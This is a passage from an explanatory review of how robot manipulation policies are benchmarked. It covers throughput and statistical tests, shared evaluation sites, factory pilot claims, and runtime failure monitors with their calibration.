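| | Average time per operation | Human-relative throughput | Success within 30 seconds | Chance of beating the human's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
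| Human steering the arm | 10.5 s | 100% | | |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | | 2.7% |

The best models took about seven times as long per operation as a person steering the same arm. Part of this gap comes from failures, since every lost item counts as 240 seconds. π0.5 lost 4.2% of its items outside the workspace, which accounts for about 10 of its 78 seconds per operation.

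The human reference, a person steering the robot arm, is also slow compared with a person working by hand. Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* reports 1,331 items an hour by hand, 330 for a person steering the arm and 64 for the π0.5 model.

The leading model depends on the measure. GR00T succeeded most often within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the highest human-relative throughput, and ACT was the most likely to beat a randomly chosen human time. ACT made more very quick placements than the others but took longer on average, so its curve starts above theirs and later crosses below.

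Positronic Robotics' *How do you know if you're making progress?* overstates the disagreement between the three measures when it says they produce "three different champions". No test could distinguish π0.5 from GR00T, and their half-point difference in human-relative throughput is well within the margin of error, so the only reversal with much support is ACT's.

*Introducing PhAIL* also states that π0.5 needs an operator every four minutes, based on a mean time between failures or assists of 4.0 minutes. A typical episode has the same time limit, and at least 64% of each model's episodes ended in a timeout, so the figure probably reflects the limit more than the robot. According to the paper's main results, the operator stopped π0.5 for safety in seven of its 165 episodes (4.2%), which is about once every hour and a half if each episode lasts about four minutes.

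Even the rate of safety stops is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 18.6% for SmolVLA and 2.0% for ACT, while its appendix gives 12.2% and 0%.

The position of the outside camera mattered more than the choice between the leading models. When the camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides, the other bin partly blocked the view. The share of items completed then fell from 57.8% to 35.6% for GR00T, but only from 51.1% to 45.0% for π0.5. Arkhangelskiy varied the arrangement and kept episode counts roughly balanced, so the models faced similar conditions overall.

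### Comparing whole curves

To test whether two policies differ, Arkhangelskiy uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between their curves:

D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)| over all times *t*.

He calculates *D* separately for each object and averages the four values. A computer pools the two policies' episodes for each object, draws two new groups from the pool at random and recalculates the average gap. It repeats this many times. If the redrawn gaps are rarely as large as the measured one, the policies probably differ. The computer draws whole episodes because placements in the same episode are not independent.

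The test can show that two curves differ, but determining which policy is better requires a separate measure, such as the average time per operation. If the curves cross, the better policy may depend on whether the user cares more about quick placements or about avoiding long delays.

Arkhangelskiy estimated the test's power by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from his data. With 25 episodes per object, the test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT in at least 80% of samples. It needed 30 to do the same for π0.5 and ACT. Comparing success rates within 30 or 60 seconds didn't detect either difference in 80% of samples with up to 30 episodes.

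He claims that the test needs about 30 times fewer rollouts than a comparison of success rates. He bases this on his estimate of 25 to 45 episodes per object, compared with the 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts that a standard binary test would need to detect a 5-point difference in success rate. But the average gaps between the curves of the closest models are 12 to 18 points. The number of rollouts needed falls roughly with the square of the difference, so a binary test would need about 6 to 13 times fewer rollouts to detect a 12- to 18-point difference. Each episode also provides several timed placements, whereas the binary calculation counts one result per rollout.

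Finding the largest gap wherever it occurs still has an advantage, because a tester rarely knows in advance which time limit would reveal it. When Arkhangelskiy applied all the tests to the same samples, with 30 episodes per object, the curve test detected 90% of differences on average over the six pairs of models, compared with 66% for success within 60 seconds.

These detection rates are probably too high. The test found a significant difference between π0.5 and GR00T in 63% of the samples of 30, even though the difference in the full data wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Random redrawing adds extra differences between the curves, and the test detects those too. The test itself seems sound, since it reported a difference in only about 6% of trials in which none existed, close to the intended 5%.

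The logrank test, an older method for timed data, also separated ACT from π0.5 and GR00T on the full data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording times instead of only success or failure. Arkhangelskiy cautions that the factor of 30 depends on his choice of binary test and on the shapes of these curves. He says the method should carry over to other tasks, but the factor may not.

He also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* identifies him as the company's founder, and Nebius, a cloud company that provides computing for PhAIL, says Positronic developed the method and operates the robots. Positronic offers the same infrastructure to customers and calls PhAIL "where we prove it works". It has less reason than Tommoro to favour a particular policy because none of the four models is its own, but it benefits if customers believe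 they need better testing. Positronic publishes the videos, robot data and analysis code, so other researchers can check the results.

### How long a run has to be

If a robot works for *T* hours without help, and its chance of needing help stays constant, we can be 95% confident that its mean time between interventions (MTBI) is at least *T*/3 hours. This is the rule of three applied to time. Showing that a robot needs help no more than once per eight-hour shift on average therefore takes 24 hours without an intervention.

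Gao and colleagues mention a report that a later model in the π series made espresso for 13 hours, and point out that a run's length doesn't establish how often people had to help. Even if nobody had helped, 13 hours would only support an MTBI of about four hours or more.

Because of drift and wear, the rate of interventions may not be constant. A robot that needs no help for six hours and then stops every ten minutes can have the same MTBI over a shift as one whose stops are evenly spread, even though their problems differ. A tester can tell them apart by recording the time of each intervention and comparing the first hours with the last. A total added up from separate runs doesn't reveal such changes. Gao and colleagues cite STRANDS, a project whose robots ran autonomously for 104 days in total across four deployments, but no single run lasted that long, so the total can't show how a robot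 performs in the fourth month of a run.

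## Shared test sites and factory trials

Tommoro designed and ran its own test of Habilis-β. If another laboratory reports a higher success rate for a rival policy, readers can't tell whether the policy is better or the test was easier. Shared test sites put many policies through the same procedure so their results can be compared. Factory trials test robots on real work, but the company that runs the trial usually decides what to publish.

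### What to fix and what to vary

To compare policies fairly, a shared test must use the same robot, cameras, objects, scene-reset procedure and scoring rules for every policy. The person scoring each trial also shouldn't know which policy is running.

Other test conditions have to vary. A test on one table under one lamp measures only how well a policy handles that setup, but Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers routinely treat the score as evidence of general skill.

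Four projects organize robot testing in different ways. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), volunteers at several universities choose their own scenes and keep conditions the same only within each comparison of two policies. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests other teams' policies on centrally run robots. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) sends the same objects to every laboratory, and *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated tasks with real ones.

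| Project | Robot | Tasks and objects | Who runs the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Same type at every site | Each volunteer's choice | Volunteers, without knowing the policy |
| RoboChallenge | The organiser's | The organiser's choice | The organiser |
| ManipulationNet | Each laboratory's own | Same kit for everyone | The laboratory under test |
| RoboDojo, real tasks | The organiser's, three types | 18 fixed tasks | The organiser |

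### Blind comparisons at many sites

Every RoboArena site has a Franka arm on a movable table, with cameras on the wrist and beside the table. A comparison has four steps:

1. A volunteer asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random. The policies run on remote computers, so the volunteer sees only two network addresses.
2. The volunteer arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
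3. The robot runs the first policy. The volunteer restores the scene as closely as possible, and the robot runs the second.
4. The volunteer gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice.

A statistical model then turns these choices into a ranking. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability score and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

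where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A beats B in two thirds of comparisons, its odds of winning are 2 to 1. If B also beats C in two thirds, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

The model keeps these odds the same for every task, which is wrong if one policy is good with drawers and another with towels. Atreya and colleagues therefore added groups of tasks to it. Each group has its own difficulty, and a policy's ability can differ between groups.

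Volunteers at seven institutions made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, they ran the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts. The average progress scores from all these rollouts gave a reference ranking. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

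This check favours RoboArena because the reference and pairwise rankings used the same scenes and volunteers and shared 1,224 rollouts, while the conventional test used different scenes. The check shows that a few comparisons can replace many on the same scenes, but not which kind of test better predicts performance in a new kitchen.

RoboArena also can't isolate the effect of one change, such as a moved camera, because volunteers change everything between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller, controlled tests for that.

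To attract volunteers, RoboArena lets a team request one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs. A catalogue entry from the data company Claru, *roboarena datadump 07 17 2026* (2026), lists 10,783 rollouts. But many of the volunteers now have their own policies in the ranking. In June, Pertsch reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026) that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had changed their procedures. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

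Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even if every recorded score is honest. Suppose two policies are equally good, and one team abandons half of the comparisons that its own policy is losing. Out of 100 comparisons started, it records 50 wins and 25 losses, a win rate of 67%. Blinding should prevent this, but teams host their own policies, so a team could tell when its policy was running by checking whether its server was busy.

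### Paid operators at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the volunteers with up to 30 full-time operators and used four types of robot: the SO-101, the Franka, a two-armed robot called YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid. It collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites from 17 September to 28 October 2026. Its network includes campuses in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China.

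One evaluation compared five VLAs with three general AI models that controlled the robots as agents: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 direct comparisons, the general models got 5.3 percentage points further through the task on average than the VLAs. But no system succeeded in more than 13% of rollouts in any of the six task categories. MolmoAct2 ranked first among the VLAs in all six categories with success rates of only 6% to 13%, so a high rank does not show that a model can do the tasks reliably.

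Several members of the RoboColosseum team also built MolmoAct2. The YAM robot uses MolmoAct2's hardware set-up, and the policies for two of the robots were trained on MolmoAct2's data. Blind scoring protects against operator bias, but it can't correct for a set-up that suits one policy.

The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. The operators recorded these ratings along with the results, so they may have given a task a high rating partly because both robots had just failed at it.

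Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on the sites by repeatedly splitting the sites into two random groups and ranking the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and YAM, but only 59% for the SO-101. Random rankings would agree on 50%. The team also reports that 4,755 comparisons reproduce 95% of the final order, but those comparisons make up 83% of the data behind that order, so some of the agreement is automatic.

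In a second track, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 25 times. People had recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the conditions were close to nominal. The best policies did far better here:

| Robot | Best policy by success rate | Success rate over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka | π0.5 | 84.0% |
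| YAM | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| G1 humanoid | none | 0% |

On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without this training and first with it. The policies' ranks also varied between robots. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between the four robots' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. The result was 0.24, and four unrelated rankings average 0.25, so the rankings agreed no more than chance would predict, although the paper calls this weak agreement. The tasks also differed between robots, so the variation in rank could come from the robots or the tasks.

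LingBot-VLA v2 scored 0% on a drawer task. Operators stopped it for safety reasons after one attempt, and the scoring rules counted the remaining 24 planned attempts as failures. This is a sensible way to penalise a dangerous policy, but the score doesn't measure how often the policy can open a drawer.

### Robots in one place

Centrally run robots remove most of the differences between sites, because every team connects its policy to the same robot. In *RoboDojo*, the organisers also standardise the lighting, workspace layout and scene resets. A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard without commercial sponsorship. The first release integrated 30 policies through a common software interface.

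RoboDojo has 18 real-world tasks on three types of robot and 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulated tasks cover generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of view, and the robot later has to pick a matching one. A policy that uses only the current image lacks the information to choose correctly.

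The simulated half gives quick feedback, and the real half tests whether an improvement still holds with real objects. But at least 24 of the simulated tasks have no real counterpart, so the two halves can't replace the paired trials needed to validate a simulator.

The main weakness of a central site is that all its results come from the same room. If the organiser's camera position suits one policy, that policy benefits in every rollout, and more rollouts won't reveal the problem. Teams can also tune their policies to a fixed set of tasks, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Xiaomi told investors in its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its robotics team won a RoboChallenge contest in June.

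### Test kits by post

*ManipulationNet* starts from a trade-off between realism, verification and access. Standard object sets allow physical tests and are widely available, but nobody checks whether a laboratory followed the rules. Competitions also use physical tests and have judges, but few teams can attend. Simulations are open to everyone and easy to check, but they leave out much of what happens in real physical contact.

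The project sends each laboratory a standard kit of objects, which the laboratory sets up with its own robot. A program on the laboratory's computer gives the task instructions in real time and sends the results to a central server, where a committee scores them by common rules. Some tasks test physical skills, such as putting pegs in holes or handling cables, and others test reasoning, such as arranging blocks according to an instruction.

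Each laboratory uses its own arm, gripper and cameras, so the score measures the whole system, and a good gripper can make up for a mediocre policy. Such a score is useful to a factory that wants to buy a complete robot, but not to a researcher comparing training methods. A laboratory can also practise with the kit before its official attempt, so its score probably reflects how a well-prepared robot performs more than how a robot performs when it has just arrived in a new building.

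### Industrial test methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has researchers on the ManipulationNet team, developed earlier kits for manufacturing, called assembly task boards. These are plates with standard parts, on which a robot inserts pegs, meshes gears, plugs in connectors and tightens fasteners. Since every laboratory can use the same board, a manufacturer can compare how quickly different robots complete each operation and how often they succeed. The boards don't test how a robot copes with a late delivery of parts or a worker walking past.

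A second NIST project tries to connect measurements of AI to what a factory cares about. NIST's *Embodied AI and Data Generation for Robotics* explains that manufacturers judge automation by figures such as yield, cycle time and overall equipment effectiveness, and struggle to predict how a new AI system will affect them. Overall equipment effectiveness is the product of three shares:

availability × speed relative to target × share of good output.

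A robot that works for 90% of its scheduled time, at full speed and with 98% good output, scores about 88%. A success rate measures only the share of output that is good.

NIST plans to run AI systems in production-like settings, measure the outcomes and add up the costs of data collection, training and deployment. By September 2025 it had published a dataset of manufactured objects and set up a partly simulated testbed with two collaborative robots. It aims to produce test methods and guidelines that others can use, but it doesn't certify particular robots as fit for a factory.

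The European Union and its member states fund testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can test AI products under realistic conditions before selling them. The network for manufacturing, AI-MATTERS, started in 2023. These sites can test a robot with a customer's own parts and at the customer's pace, which a public leaderboard can't do. But companies bring different products and questions, so their results are hard to compare. A test report may help a company obtain a certificate later, but it is not itself a certificate.

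### Xiaomi's nut-loading station

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, tests humanoid robots on its own assembly line, where a robot loads self-tapping nuts at one station. In March 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that the robot had succeeded 90.2% of the time during three hours of autonomous work. The robot also kept up with the line's fastest pace, one cycle every 76 seconds, according to the Polish technology site CHIP.pl (2026). By July the success rate had reached 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to company figures in TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

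The company's August results announcement gives the two percentages and says they refer to "dual-side tasks". It doesn't state the number of trials, how often a person had to help or how long repairs took. An accounting firm reviewed the interim financial results in the announcement, but its review doesn't cover the robots. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the July report also lacked the cycle time, the uptime and the robot's level of autonomy.

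At 76 seconds per cycle, three hours allows about 142 cycles, which gives a rough estimate of the missing trial count. The March result would then mean about 14 failures, with a 95% interval of 84% to 94% for the success rate. If the July test was equally long, 98% means three failures and an interval of 94% to 99%. The improvement since March would be too large to attribute to chance, but the test would be too short to show whether the robot is still worse than people or nearly as good. Detecting a difference between 98% and 99% takes about 2,300 cycles each for the robot and for people, or six full shifts apiece.

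CHIP.pl calculates that a 98% success rate would mean nearly eight failures over an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles, and a 99% rate nearly four. At 98%, the robot would fail about once an hour, compared with once every 13 minutes in March.

The downtime from those failures depends on the repair time, which is not given. If each repair took five minutes, the station would stop for about 35 minutes per shift, and other stations might also have to wait.

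The comparison with people may also mix two measures. TechNode gives the human figure as a "qualification rate", which could be the share of finished parts that pass inspection. A worker who drops a nut and picks up another still produces a good part. If Xiaomi counts dropped nuts as failures for the robot but not for the worker, the gap between them is smaller than the reported one. The gap is larger if the robot's successes include cycles in which a person helped.

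Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, says in EqualOcean's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* that a real factory needs 10,000 successes in 10,000 tasks. At a 98% success rate, the robot would fail 200 of them. The success rate is 90% on two newer jobs, sorting flexible side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, which means about 1,000 failures in 10,000 tasks.

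### Other factory pilots

AGIBOT, the robot maker that proposed the "Worken", claims a success rate of 99.99%. CHIP.pl reports that AGIBOT's G2 robots worked for more than 64 hours during a multi-day broadcast, carried out 64,828 operations and helped to make 17,625 tablets. It warns against comparing AGIBOT's rate with Xiaomi's 98%, because the tasks, counting method and number of robots differ.

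The size of an operation alone greatly affects the failure rate per operation. AGIBOT's figures imply about six failures in 64 hours, or one every ten hours, while Xiaomi's imply about one an hour. Xiaomi's failure rate is 200 times as high as AGIBOT's per operation but only about ten times as high per hour, because AGIBOT's robots completed an operation every 3.6 seconds on average. Even the smaller ratio depends on how each company defines failure.

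A robot can also succeed nearly every time and still be too slow. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times its Walker S2 humanoid is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. The robot still needs a person to change its hands between some tasks.

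UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, argues that this could be enough because robots don't need breaks or holidays. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis says many Chinese deployments are still proof-of-concept demonstrations.

Lau's argument holds only if the robot can run for long hours without much help. A robot at 50% of human productivity needs 16 hours to match one person's eight-hour shift, and one at 30% can't match it even by running 24 hours a day.

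## Detecting failure while the robot is working

A robot can work for 16 hours without a person beside it only if something else detects when it goes wrong. A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Unlike a benchmark, which estimates how often a robot will fail, a monitor tries to detect a failure while there is still time to act.

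### From a score to an alarm

At each moment *t*, the monitor gives the run so far a score, sₜ. A high score means that the run looks unlike a successful one, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds a threshold. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) want such a monitor to raise few alarms in successful runs and early alarms in failed ones. These goals conflict, because a lower threshold can bring earlier alarms in failed runs but also more alarms in successful ones.

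How early an alarm has to come depends on the task. If a glass is slipping out of the gripper, the alarm is useful only before the glass falls, but if the object is a sock, the alarm can come a minute later.

The detection rate is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that do. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run, or on none, has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

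Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually take the highest score in each run, so a monitor that detects failures late can still have a high AUROC. If failed runs last until the time limit and successful ones end sooner, a monitor that used elapsed time as its score would have a nearly perfect AUROC, but its alarms would come too late to help.

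### Plans that disagree and tasks that stall

Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues released in 2024, combines two signals. The first, STAC, checks whether successive action plans are consistent. A policy may predict 50 actions, execute five and then predict again, so the new plan mostly overlaps the old one. If the old plan moves the gripper to the left of a cup and the new one moves it to the right, something may be wrong. STAC samples several plans at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans over the period both cover.

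The second signal comes from a vision-language model that assesses from the camera images whether the task is progressing. It is meant to detect when a robot is stuck even though its plans are still consistent with each other. Neither signal requires recordings of failures.

How well STAC works depends on how a policy tends to fail. A policy that keeps making the same mistake has consistent plans, so STAC is less likely to detect the failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) recorded 500 runs of each of three VLAs on long LIBERO tasks and marked by hand when each failure began. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tended to swing its arm about, and OpenVLA frequently stopped moving. On tasks that the trained monitors in the comparison had not seen, a simplified STAC distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.84 for π0-FAST but only 0.64 for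 π0.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tests with π0.5, STAC's AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. Both comparisons leave out Sentinel's vision-language model, so they don't show how well the full monitor would perform.

Both signals also take time to compute. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 224 milliseconds per check for STAC, compared with 67 milliseconds for running π0.5 alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates task progress, needed 550 milliseconds per judgement. Its AUROC was 0.78 as released and 0.92 after fine-tuning on 300 successful and 300 failed runs.

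### Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions

FIPER, published by Römer and colleagues in 2025, also needs only successful runs. Its first signal measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network on images from successful runs, and its error is larger on images unlike those. The second signal measures the spread of the policy's sampled actions. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals are high.

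Requiring both reduces false alarms from harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth. But FIPER can miss a failure when the scene looks familiar or when the policy consistently chooses the wrong action. Its results also vary a lot between tasks. When Liu and colleagues tested it on recordings from a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 80% for picking up cubes, 76% for stacking plates and 51% for folding cloth.

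### Reading the policy's activations

A VLA turns each image and instruction into thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it outputs an action. A monitor can read these numbers with almost no extra computation because the VLA has already produced them.

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, feeds the robot policy's internal activations into a small network that estimates the risk of failure. The network learns from successful and failed runs, so someone has to collect failures first. It may not recognise kinds of failure that are missing from those runs.

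Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the need for failures by estimating progress instead. They label each moment of a successful run of length *T* with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts this share from the activations. The monitor's score is

sₜ = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose μ is 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 70%, perhaps because the arm is still reaching for the cup, the score is 0.45.

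Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. They also trained each monitor on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs.

| Monitor | Trained on all tasks | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar images only | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions only | 0.79 | 0.84 |
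| SAFE (simpler of two versions) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress Probes | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The unfamiliar-image signal lost most of its value on new tasks, presumably because every image of a new task is unfamiliar, even in successful runs. The progress probe used no failed runs and did nearly as well as SAFE.

Its weakness is that a successful run gets a higher and higher score if it takes longer than average, even with perfect estimates of progress. Higham and colleagues found that π0.5's successful runs took 22.5% longer when the camera moved. Such a run would end with a score of 0.225, although the delay was the only problem.

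The probe can also miss failures that barely affect the activations. In 120 runs on a real arm, its AUROC for telling failing moments from normal ones was 0.92 when the robot moved an open bag of candy, but 0.26 when the robot poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much.

The paper reports that the probe averages 0.78 over the six real tasks, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, an older monitor that measures how far the activations are from those of successful runs. But the six task scores it lists average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. With 20 runs per task, it is unclear which monitor is better on the real arm.

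### Predicting what an action will do

All the signals so far describe the present. A monitor can also look for likely failures before the arm moves by using a world model, a network that, like the learned video simulators, predicts the results of planned actions. The monitor needs only a compact numerical summary of the predicted scene, not whole images.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds these summaries to a second network, which learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. The method uses the camera images and planned actions but not the policy's activations, so it also works when the policy's internals are inaccessible.

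They tested it on simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for SAFE, though the AUROCs were closer, at 0.76 and 0.72. They reported each monitor's balanced accuracy at the threshold that maximized it, so the percentages are probably somewhat optimistic.

On real robots, the version of the detector that took earlier moments of a run into account had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93, compared with 0.50 to 0.59 for a version that judged each moment separately. History helps because the same scene can mean different things at different times. For example, an object lying on the table is normal before the robot has tried to lift it but a sign of failure afterwards.

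A monitor trained on one policy may not work for another. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on runs of π0.5 and tested it on ACT, the AUROC was 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, the AUROC was 0.56. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from a mistake, such as picking up toys in the wrong order and then going back for the one it missed. A monitor trained only on ACT runs, in which such mistakes led to failure, may classify the recovery as a failure.

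ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues built, uses one network to estimate the risk from the current image and another to predict how the planned actions will change the scene. It also estimates the risk of that predicted scene, and raises an alarm if either risk is too high. Both networks need successful and failed runs for training.

The table compares ReAP with three other monitors in simulation. Alarm time is the percentage of a failed run that had passed when the alarm came, and missed failures count as 100%.

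| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Alarm time, π0 | Balanced accuracy, π0.5 | Alarm time, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 57.8% | 24% | 55.4% | 35% |
| FIPER | 86.6% | 52% | 81.5% | 49% |
| SAFE | 86.9% | 38% | 66.8% | 61% |
| ReAP | 86.5% | 40% | 78.5% | 31% |

STAC's early alarms are of little use because STAC was only slightly more accurate than guessing. With π0, ReAP was no better than SAFE. With π0.5, ReAP gave much earlier warnings than FIPER but was slightly less accurate.

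On OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues' monitor did only slightly better when it used a prediction of the future as well as the current image. Their main score rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, and a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The current image alone scored 0.671, the prediction alone 0.683, and both together 0.701, so most of the information seems to be in the current image already. The prediction does depend on the robot's actions, since swapping them for actions from another run lowered its score to 0.618.

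### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses successful runs to limit the false-alarm rate. Scores also vary over a normal run. They may rise whenever the gripper closes, for example, so the threshold usually varies with time. In a simple version, the tester chooses a false-alarm limit α, such as 10%, and does the following:

1. Record successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, and divide them into two groups.
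2. Use the first group to calculate the average score at each time *t*, called μₜ.
3. For each of the *n* runs in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds μₜ.
4. Sort these *n* amounts from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
5. Set the threshold to μₜ + q, and raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds it.

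Suppose *n* is 19 and α is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so *q* is the second-largest of the 19 excesses. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off a false alarm only if its excess is one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

The number of calibration runs limits how low α can be. With 19 runs, the lowest possible α is 1/20, or 5%, and an α of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs.

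Park, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that the chance of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run is at most a chosen limit, α, provided that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning they are alike enough that their order carries no information. This limit applies to the average false-alarm rate across many possible calibration sets, so a particular monitor can exceed it. With 19 calibration runs and a 10% limit, one monitor's actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 26%. With 199 runs, the range narrows to roughly 6% to 14%.

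This procedure does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A program that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in about 10% of runs, chosen at random, would have the same guarantee on false alarms, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

Combining monitors also changes the guarantee on false alarms. ReAP calibrates its two risk estimates separately and raises an alarm if either is too high. If each has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined rate can be as high as 20%.

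The calibration runs also have to come from the robot doing its actual job. Bhardwaj and colleagues calibrated their simulated probe on demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs, and a policy may work at a different pace from the demonstrations. Retraining the policy changes its activations, so a monitor that reads them needs new calibration runs after every update. If the robot works continuously, someone also has to decide when one run ends and the next begins.

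### When conditions change

If someone moves a lamp, the scores of successful runs may change, and the false-alarm limit no longer applies. The false-alarm rate may rise well above 10%, or it may fall along with the detection rate, which is harder for an operator to notice.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They reran the policy with distracting objects in the scene, a reworded instruction, or both, and used these extra runs to train the monitor and calibrate its threshold. They then tested the monitor under other changes, which on the real robot included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

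The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Each figure is an average over nine threshold settings. The last column shows the F1 of a monitor that raises an alarm in every run.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
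| π0-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra runs helped in all four cases. But on the real robot with π0, both monitors scored lower than a permanent alarm. F1 favours a permanent alarm when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these runs failed. Even so, 0.54 is weak for a monitor that someone might rely on.

Collecting the extra runs takes work, but simulation can provide some of them. A monitor trained on simulated runs and calibrated on real runs under changed conditions did better than one that used only the small set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike those in the extra runs.

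### When the alarm comes

Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot properly but fails when placing it in a bowl. SAFE is trained with every moment of such a run labeled as a failure, including the good grasp. Ma and colleagues argue that this labeling causes SAFE to raise alarms too early in some runs and too late in others.

They therefore trained their own monitor, FailureSpot, in two stages. The first used rough labels calculated from the robot's planned actions, on the assumption that inconsistent or unusually large movements are signs of failure. In the second, a person marked the start of failure in 15% of the runs from three tasks. The program selected the runs for which its predictions were least certain.

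On new tasks, FailureSpot distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. The gain was smaller for π0-FAST (0.86 against 0.82) and absent for OpenVLA (0.67 against 0.68).

Most of the improvement came from the hand-marked runs. With the rough labels alone, the simpler version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.31 for π0 on new tasks, so it usually ranked normal moments as more suspicious than failing ones. Repeated failed grasps are consistent, so the rough labels marked them as normal.

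At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time was shortly before the average time at which failure began. Some alarms may still have come late, because very early alarms in other runs can offset them in the average. An alarm before the start of failure may also be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later.

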